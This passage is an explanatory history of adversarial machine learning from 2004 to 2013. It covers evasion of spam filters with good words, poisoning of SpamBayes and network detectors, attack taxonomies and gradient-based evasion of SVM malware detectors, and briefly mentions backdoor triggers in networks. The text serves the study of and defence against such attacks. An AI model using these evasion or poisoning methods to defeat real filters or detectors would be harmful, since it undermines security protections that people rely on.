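# The growth of adversarial machine learning since 2004, and why the security of deep networks lagged behind

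## What adversarial machine learning studies

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on learning systems and of defences against them. A learning system is a program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. This exposes it to attacks that ordinary software does not face, such as misleading examples slipped into its training data or misleading inputs shown to it after training. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, includes in the field attacks that exploit the statistical nature of these systems, but classes a break-in at the server on which a model runs as ordinary cybersecurity.

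Adversarial machine learning began around 2004 with attacks on spam filters and expanded in 2013 to deep networks, the kind of model behind modern image recognition and chatbots. The field has now produced well over ten thousand papers. Some claim that researchers underexplored the security of deep networks while the networks improved quickly. Whether that is true depends a good deal on what "underexplored" means, and the possible meanings are easier to tell apart once the reader knows the basic concepts.

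### How a classifier learns

Much of the field concerns classifiers, models that assign an input to one of several classes. A spam filter is a simple case, and Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2017), in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (the journal version dates from 2014), describe a common design. The filter has a list of words. For each email it records a 1 for every listed word that occurs and a 0 for every word that does not, which turns the email into a row of numbers x₁, x₂, …, xₙ. It then computes a score:

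g(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + w₀

The numbers w are the weights. A word with a positive weight pushes the email towards "spam" and a word with a negative weight pushes it towards "legitimate". If the total is below zero, the filter lets the email through.

To set the weights, the designer collects emails that people have already labelled and chooses a loss, a formula whose value grows as the model's scores disagree more with the labels. Training is the search for weights that make the loss small. The computer usually calculates the gradient of the loss, which lists how fast the loss would rise if each weight were increased slightly on its own. It then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the process many times.

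The spam filter is a linear model, so each word adds a fixed amount to the score, whatever else the email contains. A deep network stacks many layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's numbers and passes them through a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The last layer gives one score per class. Training still uses a gradient and small steps, but there may be millions or billions of weights, and the effect of one pixel on the result depends on all the other pixels. An attacker can therefore use a linear model's weights to read off which words matter most, but cannot do the same for pixels in a deep network.

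A deep network has a gradient, which the designer calculates to work out how to change the weights. An attacker can use the same calculation to work out how to change the input while the weights stay fixed. Most of the attacks on deep networks in later sections rely on this.

### The assumption that an attacker breaks

A designer tests a classifier by keeping some labelled examples out of training and measuring accuracy, the share of them that the model classifies correctly. This accuracy reliably predicts performance in use only if the inputs there resemble the designer's examples. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) describes this as the traditional setting of machine learning, where examples are "independent and identically distributed". They all come from the same source with the same probabilities, and one example carries no information about the next.

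An attacker can violate both parts of the assumption that inputs are independent and identically distributed. Inputs built to fool the model may be ones that would almost never occur by chance, so they no longer come from the same distribution as the training data. The attacker can also send a successful input repeatedly, or use the model's answer to one attempt to design the next, so the inputs are no longer independent.

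In a small invented example, two word changes are enough to get spam past the filter. Here "pharmacy" has weight 3, "discount" 1.5, "meeting" −2 and "agenda" −1.5, and w₀ is −0.5. An email with "pharmacy" and "discount" scores 4, so the filter blocks it. Misspelling "pharmacy" lowers the score by 3, and adding "meeting" lowers it by another 2. The score is now −1 and the email goes through, though the message has hardly changed for a reader. Biggio and colleagues point out that this kind of strategy is optimal for an attacker who knows the weights and may change at most n words. The attacker goes through the words from the largest absolute weight to the smallest, removing those that count towards spam and adding those that count against it, and stops after n changes.

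They also write the broken assumption down. Within a class such as spam, some share of the examples has passed through an attacker's hands (A = true) and the rest has not (A = false), so the distribution of inputs X within a class Y is a mixture:

p(X | Y) = p(X | Y, A = true) · p(A = true | Y) + p(X | Y, A = false) · p(A = false | Y)

Examples the attacker has not altered can still be assumed to come from the same distribution as the training data. The training data gives no guidance about altered examples, because the attacker chooses their distribution after seeing the model or guessing at it. Collecting more ordinary email therefore does not help much, and the designer has to simulate the attack instead.

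### Kinds of attack and threat models

Attacks differ in when they happen and what they are meant to achieve. The table uses the categories of Vassilev and colleagues and lists model extraction separately from attacks on the privacy of the training data.

| Attack | When | What the attacker controls | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | After training | The input | A wrong answer on that input |
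| Poisoning | During training | Part of the training data, or the weights | A model that later fails, on chosen inputs or in general |
| Backdoor | During training and again in use | Training data or weights, and the later input | A chosen wrong answer whenever a trigger appears |
| Model extraction | After training | Queries to the model | Information about the model, up to a working copy |
| Privacy attacks on data | After training | Queries to the model | Information about the training data, such as whether one person's record was in it |

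Adversarial examples, the altered inputs in evasion attacks, have received by far the most attention in work on deep networks. Backdoors are an unusual form of poisoning because the attacker has to act twice, first to plant the behaviour and then to set it off with a trigger. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) reproduces an example in which a network reads a stop sign correctly until a small mark appears on it, and then reads it as a speed limit sign.

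A threat model specifies the attacker's goal, knowledge and means, much of which the name of an attack leaves out. "The model is vulnerable to evasion" might refer to an attacker who has a copy of the weights and a week of computing time, or to one who can only put tape on an object the model has to recognize.

An attacker usually aims to violate integrity, availability or privacy. A spammer trying to get one kind of message past a filter attacks integrity, since everyone else's email can still work. An attacker can also target availability by poisoning the filter until it blocks legitimate messages and users switch it off. Goals also vary in specificity. An attacker may want any wrong answer or a particular one, and may target a single input or as many as possible.

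Attackers differ in how much they know about the target model. In the white-box setting, the attacker has the model's training data, design and weights. Few real attackers know this much, but the setting is a useful worst case, because a defence that depends on the attacker's ignorance fails once the attacker learns how it works. In the black-box setting, the attacker can only send inputs and look at outputs. Biggio and Roli qualify the claim that such an attacker needs no real knowledge of the features, the learning algorithm or the training data. Anyone who attacks an animal classifier, for example, knows that it takes in pixels and was trained on pictures of animals. That is often enough to train a stand-in model, called a surrogate, on similar data. An attack built on the surrogate may then transfer, meaning that it also works on the target. Many grey-box cases fall between these two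 settings, such as an attacker who knows the network's design but not its weights.

Means covers which data the attacker can touch, how many examples, and how far each can change. The limits come from the application. A malware author can add code that never runs but cannot delete the part that does the damage. For images, researchers mostly set a perturbation budget ε, the largest change they allow, and different ways of measuring the change produce different attacks: a limit on the change to each single pixel gives a faint pattern over the whole picture, while a limit on the sum of all changes tends to give a few strongly altered dots. With a budget in place, evasion becomes an optimisation problem. If f_k(x′) is the model's score for the true class k of the altered input x′, and f_l(x′) its score for another class l, the attacker looks for the x′ that makes

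max over l ≠ k of f_l(x′) − f_k(x′)

as large as possible while the distance between x′ and the original x stays within ε. Once the expression is above zero, the model is wrong.

An experiment by Biggio and colleagues shows how much the details of a threat model matter. They simulated attacks on an identity check that combines a face matcher and a fingerprint matcher. The impostor tried to pass as a particular client and could fake only one trait. The impostor knew who the client was and which traits the system used, but not how it combined the scores. Without an attack, the system could accept 90% of genuine users while wrongly accepting 1 impostor in 1,000. It accepted about 10% of impostors with a fake face and about 70% with a fake fingerprint. One fake was therefore often enough, although designers commonly believed such systems were safer because an impostor would have to fake both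 traits. The simulation also assumed that every fake was a perfect replica, which Biggio and colleagues themselves call possibly too pessimistic. Clumsier fakes would lower the acceptance rates, so readers need to know the threat model to interpret the results.

### Robust accuracy and the security evaluation curve

Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. RobustBench, a public leaderboard for image classifiers, gives one model from 2019 a robust accuracy of 59.53% on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour pictures in ten classes. The attack was AutoAttack, a fixed set of several attack methods, with ε = 8/255, meaning that each pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 255, could change by up to 8. The figure can't be interpreted without the dataset, attack and budget. It is an upper limit on the model's accuracy against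 the best possible attack within the budget, so a better attack can only lower it. Much of the history of defences consists of better attacks lowering such figures.

The ranking of models can change with the attack budget, so the security evaluation curve plots accuracy across a range of attack strengths, starting from zero. Suppose one image classifier gets 95% right with no attack, 60% at ε = 4/255 and 15% at ε = 8/255, while a second gets 88%, 74% and 58%. Anyone who measures accuracy only without an attack will choose the first, even though it is less accurate at both attack strengths.

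Biggio and colleagues saw this happen with a real model, a detector of network intrusions. The detector learns what normal traffic looks like from 20,000 recorded packets and raises an alarm at anything unusual. One setting of the learning algorithm, γ, controls how closely the model fits individual training examples. With no attack, γ = 0.5 performed slightly better than γ = 0.01. The simulated attacker then added harmless packets with the same mix of bytes as real intrusions to the training data. The γ = 0.5 model became the worse of the two when the planted packets made up only about 1% of the training set, while the γ = 0.01 model's performance barely changed until they passed 30%. The γ = 0.5 model had learned to treat traffic very similar to each planted packet as normal, and the real intrusions were similar enough to match.

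In their spam experiment, eight linear filters, built from two learning methods and four sizes of word list, performed almost equally on unaltered email, so the ordinary test could not distinguish them. Differences appeared as the spammer changed more words per message, and logistic regression with 20,000 words performed best throughout. But after 30 to 50 changed words, depending on the filter, all the spam got through.

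For deep networks, *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) makes the same argument against reporting only a few chosen budgets and adds a second curve, which plots accuracy against the attacker's effort, measured in computation steps or queries. A defence whose accuracy falls to zero after 100 steps is more resistant than one whose accuracy falls to zero after 10. How much this difference matters depends on the attacker, since 90 extra steps take little time on a modern computer, but 90,000 extra queries to a company's service may be expensive or get the account closed.

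### What "underexplored" can mean

In *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning*, Papernot (2018) made an early and careful version of the claim, writing that the technical community's understanding of these vulnerabilities "remains limited but expanding". Less careful versions leave out "but expanding", and it is often unclear which of at least four things they mean.

The bluntest claim about the lag is that hardly anyone studied the subject. This is easy to check once the years and the kind of model are specified. Biggio and Roli complain that many papers on deep networks treat 2014 as the beginning of the field, when work on simpler models was already ten years old. The claim can therefore be true of deep networks in a given year but false of machine learning as a whole.

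The claim may instead be that there was little work on security compared with the work on making models more capable. Security research can grow quickly and still shrink as a share of machine learning research. Testing this claim requires counting both kinds of work and making a separate judgment about what share would have been enough.

Security may instead have lagged because much of the research studies unrealistic attacks. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) draws on the evaluation of a deployed system built on deep networks, and supports an earlier critique of research on attacks that make only small changes to an input. According to that critique, no realistic scenario requires the change to be imperceptible, and a less sophisticated attack would work in many scenarios. Experience with one system cannot settle the matter for all of them. But if the critique is right,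 the security of the systems people use could still be poorly understood despite thousands of papers.

The last possibility is that researchers attacked deep networks far more than they defended them. Defence is harder, because an attack needs only one input that fails, while a defence has to hold for every input within the budget, including those nobody has tried. Vassilev and colleagues describe many existing defences as limited and empirical, used because they appear to work rather than because anyone has proved that they do. Working defences could therefore be scarce even if researchers put as much effort into defence as into attack.

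The four can come apart, and each can hold for some years and not for others. Later sections test each of them.

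## Attacks on spam filters and other simple models, 2004 to 2010

In January 2004 the programmer John Graham-Cumming gave a talk at the MIT Spam Conference on ways to get spam past POPFile, a filter he had written himself. POPFile was a Bayesian filter, by then the standard type according to Yerazunis (2004), in *The Spam-Filtering Accuracy Plateau at 99.9% Accuracy*, a paper from the same conference. Such a filter counts how often each word occurs in spam and in legitimate mail. The simplest version, naive Bayes, treats words as independent of one another and gives each word the weight

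log( P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate) )

The filter adds up these weights, so naive Bayes is a linear model like the spam filter in the previous section. Words with negative weights are more common in legitimate mail than in spam, and spam researchers call them good words. In *So Far, So Good*, Graham (2003) observed that a spammer could get past a Bayesian filter only by using more good words or fewer bad ones. Spammers were already trying both but had not yet succeeded.

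Graham-Cumming first tried adding random words to a short spam message, but only 0.04% of the altered messages got through (Graham-Cumming, 2006, *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*). To get feedback, he then sent himself the same message 10,000 times with different random words. Each copy contained a web bug, a remote image that lets the sender detect when someone has opened the mail. Whenever a copy got through, he used its words to train a second filter, called an "evil" filter in the BBC report quoted by Slashdot's *Armoring Spam Against Anti-Spam Filters* (2004). This gave him a small set of words that could get spam past POPFile.

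The words included "Berkshire" and "Marriott". In *spam classification breaker*, a discussion on a Python mailing list, one contributor guessed that Graham-Cumming had once attended a conference in Berkshire and stayed at the Marriott. That would make them good words in his mailbox but useless in most others. A spammer would have to repeat the 10,000 messages for each victim, who could stop the attack by switching off remote images. Graham-Cumming called the attack impractical.

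However, many people share a filter with their whole organisation, and *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, a paper by Wittel and Wu from later in 2004, suggested that the attack might be worthwhile against such filters. Wittel and Wu also tested an easier attack that needs no feedback. They added words to one short spam message, making 1,000 versions for each number of words. A filter called CRM114 caught every version. SpamBayes, a popular Bayesian filter, let none through as legitimate when they added 100 random dictionary words, but let through 943 of 1,000 when they added 100 common English words. With 50 common words, it classified most versions as "unsure". The test message had very little header information, which most Bayesian filters rely on heavily, so SpamBayes may do better on real mail.

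### A worked example

Suppose a filter blocks any email that scores above 2. The word "viagra" scores +3 and "free" scores +1.5, so an email containing both words scores 4.5 and is blocked. The spammer wants to keep both words because they sell the product. Adding a good word worth −1.2 and another worth −1.0 lowers the score to 2.3, which is still too high. A third good word, worth −0.8, lowers it to 1.5, and the email passes.

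The attack is this easy because the spammer in the example knows every weight. Much of the early research studied cases where the filter's designer expects the attack, or where the spammer does not know the weights.

### Filtering as a game

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, modelled spam filtering as a game between a classifier and an adversary. Each change to a message costs the adversary something, and each spam message that gets through earns a fixed amount. Let gap(x) be the amount by which message x scores above the threshold, gᵢ the reduction in score from change i, and cᵢ the cost of that change. The adversary sets each δᵢ to 1 (make the change) or 0 (don't) so as to

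minimise Σ cᵢδᵢ, subject to Σ gᵢδᵢ ≥ gap(x)

In the worked example the gap is 2.5. If each added word costs 1, the lowest-cost way to close it is to add all three words, for a total of 3. The adversary makes the changes only if a delivered message earns more than 3. When all changes cost the same, the adversary can start with the words that close the gap most. When costs differ, the problem is a version of the knapsack problem, which has no known fast exact solution, so Dalvi and colleagues used an approximation.

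The classifier then moves. Its designer assumes that spammers play this strategy, written A, and recalculates how likely each message x′ is to be spam:

P_A(x′ | spam) = Σ P(x | spam), summed over all x for which A(x) = x′

The new filter identifies which spam messages the adversary would have turned into exactly the message it is checking, and adds up their probabilities. The old filter classifies the email that scored 1.5 in the example as legitimate, but the new filter can block it because a spammer would produce that same email from one containing "viagra" and "free".

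Dalvi and colleagues compared naive Bayes with an adversary-aware filter on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. With no attack, naive Bayes missed 94 of the spam messages. When the adversary could add up to 20 words per message, naive Bayes missed all 481, while the adversary-aware filter missed 93 and blocked no legitimate mail. When the adversary could only replace words with synonyms, naive Bayes missed 408 spam messages and the adversary-aware filter missed 164.

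These results show the defence at its best, because both sides know each other's costs and the original filter's weights, the adversary assumes that the filter's designer does not expect an attack, and the designer has guessed the adversary's strategy exactly. Dalvi and colleagues also ran the version with added words for many rounds, and the filter's performance never settled but alternated between two levels. Good words that the adversary adds become common in spam, so they stop being good words and the adversary drops them. They then disappear from spam and become good words again.

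### Attackers who do not know the filter

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, called it unrealistic to assume that the attacker knows the filter perfectly. Their attacker starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it passes, and can submit other messages to see what happens. If c(x) is 1 for a blocked message and 0 for one that passes, and a(x) is what message x costs the attacker compared with the ideal sales pitch, the lowest possible cost is

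MAC(c, a) = min a(x) over all x with c(x) = 0

Lowd and Meek used the term adversarial classifier reverse engineering (ACRE) for the task of finding a message that passes at this cost. A type of filter is ACRE learnable if some algorithm always finds such a message using a number of queries that grows only polynomially with the number of features and the sizes of the filter and of the two starting messages. It is ACRE k-learnable if, under the same limit on queries, some algorithm always finds a message that costs at most k times the minimum. The attacker only has to learn enough about the filter to find one low-cost message that passes, not reconstruct the whole filter.

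The spammer learns most from queries near the threshold. In the worked example, adding the word worth −0.8 to the original email lowers its score from 4.5 to 3.7, so the filter still blocks it and the spammer learns very little. Adding the same word to a message that scores 2.1 makes it pass, so the spammer can identify a good word with one query. To find such a message, the spammer starts with the blocked message and changes one feature at a time to match one that passes. At some point the filter's answer flips, and the versions just before and after the flip differ in one feature and lie on either side of the threshold.

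When features are numbers that can take any value, the attacker then changes each of the other features until the answer flips again. A feature that needs only a small change has a large weight. The lowest-cost disguise changes only the feature with the most weight per unit of cost. Lowd and Meek proved that this method comes as close to the minimum cost as the attacker likes.

Words are harder because each is either in the message or not, so the attacker cannot increase one gradually. Lowd and Meek proved that even deciding whether a given word can ever affect the filter's answer is NP-complete, so no efficient method is known. They also proved that the attacker does not need to decide this if all changes are equally undesirable to the attacker. The attacker starts with the list of changes that would turn the ideal spam message into the message that passes. The algorithm then removes any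 change the message can pass without, and replaces two changes with one new change wherever the message still passes. When no such step is left, the list is at most twice as long as the shortest possible one. If a list less than half as long existed, its most helpful change would help more than the two least helpful changes on the current list combined, and the algorithm would have swapped them.

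To test the algorithm, Lowd and Meek trained two linear filters on 500,000 Hotmail messages that the recipients had labelled. One used naive Bayes and the other maximum entropy, a form of logistic regression. The simulated attackers used three word lists and ran the attack 1,000 times for each combination of filter and list.

| Attacker's word list | Filter | Median words changed | Median cost relative to the minimum | Median queries |
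|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23,000 dictionary words | Naive Bayes | 23 | 1.14 | 261,000 |
| 23,000 dictionary words | Maximum entropy | 10 | 1.17 | 119,000 |
| 1,000 most common words | Naive Bayes | 34 | 1.11 | 25,000 |
| 1,000 most common words | Maximum entropy | 12 | 1.11 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 random words | Naive Bayes | 31 | 1.12 | 23,000 |
| 1,000 random words | Maximum entropy | 12 | 1.16 | 9,000 |

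The cost was never more than 1.5 times the minimum, well below the proven limit of 2. However, the table leaves out the runs in which the attacker could not find a first pair of messages, one on each side of the threshold. These made up 16.3% of the runs against naive Bayes and 27.6% of those against maximum entropy. Sending thousands of test messages to one account would also probably be noticed, though Lowd and Meek expected that an attacker who knows about email could manage with far fewer.

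A spammer would get more use out of a word list that works for many messages. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, also from 2005, Lowd and Meek measured how many added words it takes to get half of the blocked spam through the same two types of filter. Random dictionary words made messages look more like spam, because so many spammers were already adding them. With common words, it took between about 850 and 2,100. Words that are frequent in ordinary English but rare in spam worked much better. For naive Bayes, 112 words chosen by comparing Reuters news articles with spam were enough, and for maximum entropy, 149 chosen with the help of Usenet postings were enough. All of these lists came from public text, with no access to the filter. An attacker who could also send test messages through the filter needed only 30 words.

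### Poisoning the training data

Filters learn from new mail, so a spammer can also change the filter itself. In 2006 Graham-Cumming tried to make all spam words weaker evidence of spam. Many filters estimate how strongly a word points to spam by dividing the number of spam messages containing it by the total number of spam messages. He sent a filter many spam messages that each contained one random eight-letter string, such as "HLAHEJGE". These increased the total without adding to the count for any real spam word. The filter's detection rate fell from 99.80% to just under 97%, but it took 341,700 extra messages to get 101 spam messages delivered.

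In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues described an attack that took much less effort and had a different aim, which was to make SpamBayes block legitimate mail until the user gives up on the filter. They assumed that the victim retrains the filter regularly, for example once a week, and that the attacker's emails enter the training data correctly labelled as spam. The attacker can write anything in the body of an email but does not control the headers.

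SpamBayes gives each word w a raw score between 0 (legitimate) and 1 (spam):

P(w) = s(w) / (s(w) + h(w))

where s(w) is the share of spam training messages that contain the word and h(w) the share of legitimate ones. The filter moves the scores of rare words towards a default value and then combines the scores of the most telling words in a message. If the result is at most 0.15, the message is legitimate. If it is above 0.9, the message is spam, and anything in between is "unsure".

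An invented example shows why a few emails can do so much damage. In a training set of 5,000 legitimate and 5,000 spam messages, the word "invoice" occurs in 50 legitimate messages and 5 spam messages, so its raw score is about 0.09. After an attacker sends 100 emails containing "invoice", the word occurs in 105 of 5,100 spam messages, and its score rises to about 0.67. The 100 emails are only 1% of the training data, but they outnumber all the other messages that contain "invoice". If each email contains a whole dictionary, the same happens to thousands of words at once.

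Nelson and colleagues tested this dictionary attack on 10,000 training messages, half of them spam, from a collection built on email from the company Enron. One version used a standard English dictionary of 98,568 words. Another used the 90,000 most frequent words in Usenet postings, including slang and common misspellings, and did more damage. With 101 attack emails, about 1% of the training messages, the Usenet version caused the filter to misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. The 1% figure understates the size of the attack because the emails are very long. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that at 2% of the messages, the attack emails contained about 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail. A simple check on length might therefore catch them.

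A focused attack blocks a particular email, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. The attacker sends spam containing words that are likely to appear in the bid, such as the competitor's name and products. Nelson and colleagues tried this on 20 target emails, adding 300 attack emails to an inbox of 5,000. When the attacker guessed 30% of the words in each target, the filter's classification changed for 60% of the targets.

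They also proposed two defences. Reject On Negative Impact (RONI) tests each new email before the filter learns from it. It trains two small filters on the same 20 messages, adding the new email to only one of them, and compares their results on 50 other messages. It repeats this five times and rejects the email if it causes too many extra errors. Each dictionary attack email caused the filter to misclassify at least 6.8 more legitimate messages on average, while ordinary spam emails caused at most 4.4, so a simple cut-off separated them perfectly. RONI failed against the focused attack because that attack targets a future email, and the test messages may not reveal the damage. The other defence recalculates the thresholds for "legitimate" and "spam" from the training data. It stopped the filter from classifying legitimate mail as spam, but the filter then labelled almost all spam "unsure",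 even when the attacker controlled only 1% of the messages.

Researchers poisoned other security systems too. Newsome, Karp and Song (2006) attacked Polygraph, a system that learns to recognise computer worms whose code changes from copy to copy. In one attack, which they analysed but did not try on a real system, the attacker adds features of harmless traffic to the worms Polygraph learns from, so that it later blocks harmless traffic with those features. Rubinstein and colleagues (2009) attacked a detector that learns the normal pattern of traffic across a network and looks for deviations, such as the flood of traffic in a denial-of-service attack. The attacker sends irregular extra traffic along one route while the detector is learning, so the detector learns to treat large swings on that route as normal. This raised the rate of missed attacks eight- to tenfold. A more robust version of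 the detector roughly halved the attacker's success rate, but worked less well on unpoisoned data.

### A taxonomy of attacks

In 2006 people still used "poisoning" loosely. Graham-Cumming's article of that year applies it both to adding words to a spam message and to corrupting the filter's training data. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno and colleagues, 2006) offered a clearer vocabulary. Nelson and colleagues, several of whom had worked on this vocabulary, summarise it as three independent distinctions. The first concerns the attacker's influence. A causative attack changes the training data, while an exploratory attack only sends carefully chosen inputs to the trained model. The other two, discussed in the previous section, concern the attacker's goal. An attack violates integrity or availability, and it is either targeted at particular inputs or indiscriminate.

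Lowd and Meek's attacks are exploratory, and the dictionary attack on SpamBayes is a causative, indiscriminate attack on availability. The focused attack differs only in being targeted, but that was enough to defeat RONI. The taxonomy was useful partly because it separated the method of attack from the resulting harm. A causative attack can let spam through, as Graham-Cumming's random strings did, or block legitimate mail, and a filter protected against one may still be vulnerable to the other. Most later researchers call causative attacks "poisoning" and exploratory ones "evasion", but the distinctions are still used.

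### Why the field dates itself to 2004

Biggio and Roli name the paper by Dalvi and colleagues as the first in adversarial machine learning, to the best of their knowledge. It appeared in August 2004, seven months after Graham-Cumming's talk, but attacks on learning filters are older than both. In *The Spammer's Compendium*, a set of slides from January 2003, Graham-Cumming (2003) already reported that spammers seemed to be responding to POPFile and similar programs. In theoretical work, Kearns and Li (1993) had put bounds on the error that an adversary can cause by controlling a given fraction of the training examples. Before 2004, Matsumoto and colleagues had also fooled fingerprint recognition systems with fake fingers made of plastic-like materials.

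2004 is therefore a conventional starting point, but a reasonable one, because Dalvi and colleagues were, as far as they knew, the first to treat an adaptive adversary systematically, and later research built on their paper. By 2007 the subject had a workshop at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The claim that hardly anyone studied the security of machine learning is hard to defend for the years after 2007, at least if it includes simple models.

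### What spammers did instead

These studies may not have described what spammers were doing. In *interesting paper*, a message to the SpamBayes mailing list, Mason (2008) wrote that he had not seen spammers use attacks like the dictionary attack. He also remarked that it closely resembled an attack in a 2004 technical report he had co-written.

Biggio and Roli describe how, from 2005, many spammers put their text into attached images, where text-based filters could not detect it. Filter designers responded by storing digital fingerprints of known spam images and by using text recognition software to extract the words. Spammers then added random noise to the images, much like the distortion that websites apply to letters to keep out bots. The noise defeated both countermeasures, so designers trained classifiers on simple visual features of the images. Image spam later declined, perhaps because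 detection had improved, though sending images in bulk also takes more bandwidth than sending text.

The models of Dalvi and colleagues and of Lowd and Meek did not cover this move. In both, the attacker changes features that the filter measures, at a known penalty, but the spammers put their message where the filter did not measure any features.

### Early defences

The simplest defence was to block remote images and delivery failure reports, which made it harder for spammers to learn which messages got through. But a spammer could open an account with the same email provider and see the results directly, and the word lists that Lowd and Meek built from public text required no feedback.

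Designers could also retrain the filter on attacked messages, real or simulated. The adversary-aware filter of Dalvi and colleagues used the same idea, as did adversarial training for deep networks years later. Lowd and Meek found in preliminary tests that frequent retraining on recent mail worked well, especially when they duplicated the newest messages to give them extra weight. Retraining protects against the attacks in the training data, but a spammer can switch to others, as in the repeated game. Frequent retraining also gives an attacker more chances to poison the filter. The dictionary attack on SpamBayes, for example, depends on the victim retraining the filter on incoming mail.

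Another idea was to spread the weights evenly over many words. In the worked example, three good words were enough because each had a large weight. If each good word could lower the score by at most 0.3, the spammer would need nine. Results from the two Hotmail filters suggest that this can help. Without an attack, the maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes, but its weights were more extreme. An attacker who could send queries typically needed 10 to 12 changes to get past it, compared with 23 to 34 for naive Bayes.

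The advantage depended on what the attacker knew. Naive Bayes was on the whole slightly easier to fool when attackers chose words from public text without testing them, because they could not find the few words with extreme weights in the other filter. Evenly distributed weights only make the attack longer, since a spammer who can add enough words will still get through, and adding words takes little effort.

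## Attacks by gradient, and why deep networks were not yet examined, 2010 to 2013

By 2010 researchers who studied attacks on learning systems had an annual workshop, AISec (Artificial Intelligence and Security). An invited talk there that year grew into *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a survey by Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011) that shares its title with the later NIST taxonomy. Huang and colleagues describe learning as a game. The designer first chooses a learning algorithm, and the attacker, who may know that choice, then decides how to alter the training data, the later inputs or both. They also add privacy violations to the 2006 taxonomy.

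One of their examples is a slower version of the attack on the network traffic detector in the previous section. In this "boiling frog" attack, the attacker increases the extra traffic by a fixed percentage every week while the detector keeps retraining, so each week looks only slightly more unusual than the last. With growth of 5% or 15% a week, the detector missed significantly more attacks within a few weeks. Growth of 1% or 2% took many weeks to have the same effect but was harder to notice.

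In September 2012 researchers in the field met at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science meetings. The organisers wanted to bring security and machine learning researchers together, according to *Machine Learning Methods for Computer Security* (Joseph, Laskov and colleagues, 2013). They called the study of learning under attack an emerging discipline, with little research so far on methods with provable guarantees. Joseph and colleagues list game theory, digital forensics and deceptive advertisements among the topics of the 22 invited talks, but not deep networks. They mention computer vision only among other possible applications, mainly in connection with biometrics.

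### The hope that nonlinear models were safer

Earlier evasion attacks worked on linear filters and a few other models with simple boundaries between classes. Against a linear filter, one list of good words works for all spam. No such list exists for a nonlinear model, so designers had some reason to hope these models would be harder to evade.

The nonlinear model that security researchers used most in these experiments was a kind of support vector machine (SVM). A linear SVM draws a straight boundary that leaves the widest possible gap between two classes. A nonlinear SVM compares a new input x with selected training examples xᵢ, called support vectors:

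g(x) = Σ αᵢyᵢk(x, xᵢ) + b

Here yᵢ is +1 for a malicious example and −1 for a legitimate one, αᵢ is its weight, b is a constant, and k measures similarity. The usual choice for k is the RBF kernel, exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²), which is 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they become less alike. The model classifies x as malicious if g(x) is above zero.

Šrndić and Laskov (2013), in *Detection of Malicious PDF Files Based on Hierarchical Document Structure*, tested such a model on PDF files, which can carry code that exploits flaws in the program that opens them. Their detector uses the file's structure rather than its code. A PDF is a tree of objects, and each feature records whether a particular path exists in that tree. The path /OpenAction/JS, for a script that runs when someone opens the file, suggests malware, while /Metadata suggests a harmless file. With 6,087 such features, the RBF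 model missed 44 of about 38,000 malicious files and raised 10 false alarms on about 90,000 harmless ones.

Šrndić and Laskov then simulated an attacker who knows the whole model and can add content to a malicious file but not remove any, since removal might break the attack. Adding the features with the most negative weights got a file past the linear SVM, but the same file did not get past the RBF model. For a stronger attack, they picked the harmless file that the model classified most confidently and copied all its features into the feature lists of 5,000 malicious files. The linear SVM's accuracy fell to about 50%. The RBF model had missed 28 of the malicious files before the attack and missed 30 after it. They report this as a success rate of 0.025%, though 2 in 5,000 is 0.04%.

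Šrndić and Laskov called the robustness surprising and said they had no rigorous explanation for it. They suspected that the nonlinear model was hard to evade because an attacker could not easily work backwards from its output to the features that caused it. They also suggested that interpretable models might be easier to evade in general.

### Why the inference failed

In this attack, Šrndić and Laskov used the RBF model only to choose the harmless file, and then made the same additions to every malicious file. They did not try to find the best additions. They recognised that this was a nonconvex optimisation problem, where a search can get stuck at a solution that is only locally best.

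A small invented detector shows what such an attack can miss. It compares each file with three training files. The malicious one has features A, B, C and D. One harmless file has E and F, and the other has A, B, E, G and H. The score is the similarity to the malicious file minus the similarities to the two harmless files. With γ = 0.5, each feature in which two files differ multiplies their similarity by about 0.61.

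The detector is slightly more confident about the harmless file with E and F, which scores −1.03, than about the other, which scores −1.00. The malicious file scores 0.87. If the attacker copies E and F into it, the score is still 0.15, so the detector blocks it. If the attacker instead adds one feature at a time, always choosing the one that lowers the score most, the choices are E, then G, then H. The score falls to 0.39, 0.09 and −0.17, and the file passes. The attack works because the harmless file with five features already shared A and B with the malicious one, so it was easier to imitate.

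An experiment that copies a single file can't show whether the real detector had gaps like this. The 0.025% measures the success of one attack, and a better attack could raise it.

### Gradient descent on the input

Later in 2013 Biggio, Corona and colleagues, in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, published an attack that consults the model at every step. Šrndić and Laskov were among the eight authors. For a malicious input x⁰, the attacker looks for the input x that makes

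g(x) as small as possible, subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max

where d measures how far the two inputs differ and d_max is the perturbation budget. The attacker doesn't stop as soon as the score falls below zero, because the designer could block an input that barely passes by moving the threshold slightly.

The search has four steps:

1. Start at x⁰ and calculate the gradient of g with respect to the input.
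2. Move the input a small distance in the direction that lowers g fastest.
3. If the input is now outside the budget, move it back to the edge.
4. Repeat until the score almost stops falling.

If a feature is a count and can only change by whole numbers, the attacker picks the possible change that best matches the gradient. Biggio and colleagues adapted the idea from earlier work by Polina Golland on which changes to an input most affect a classifier's output.

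For a linear model, the gradient is just the list of weights, so it is the same for every input. For the RBF model it is

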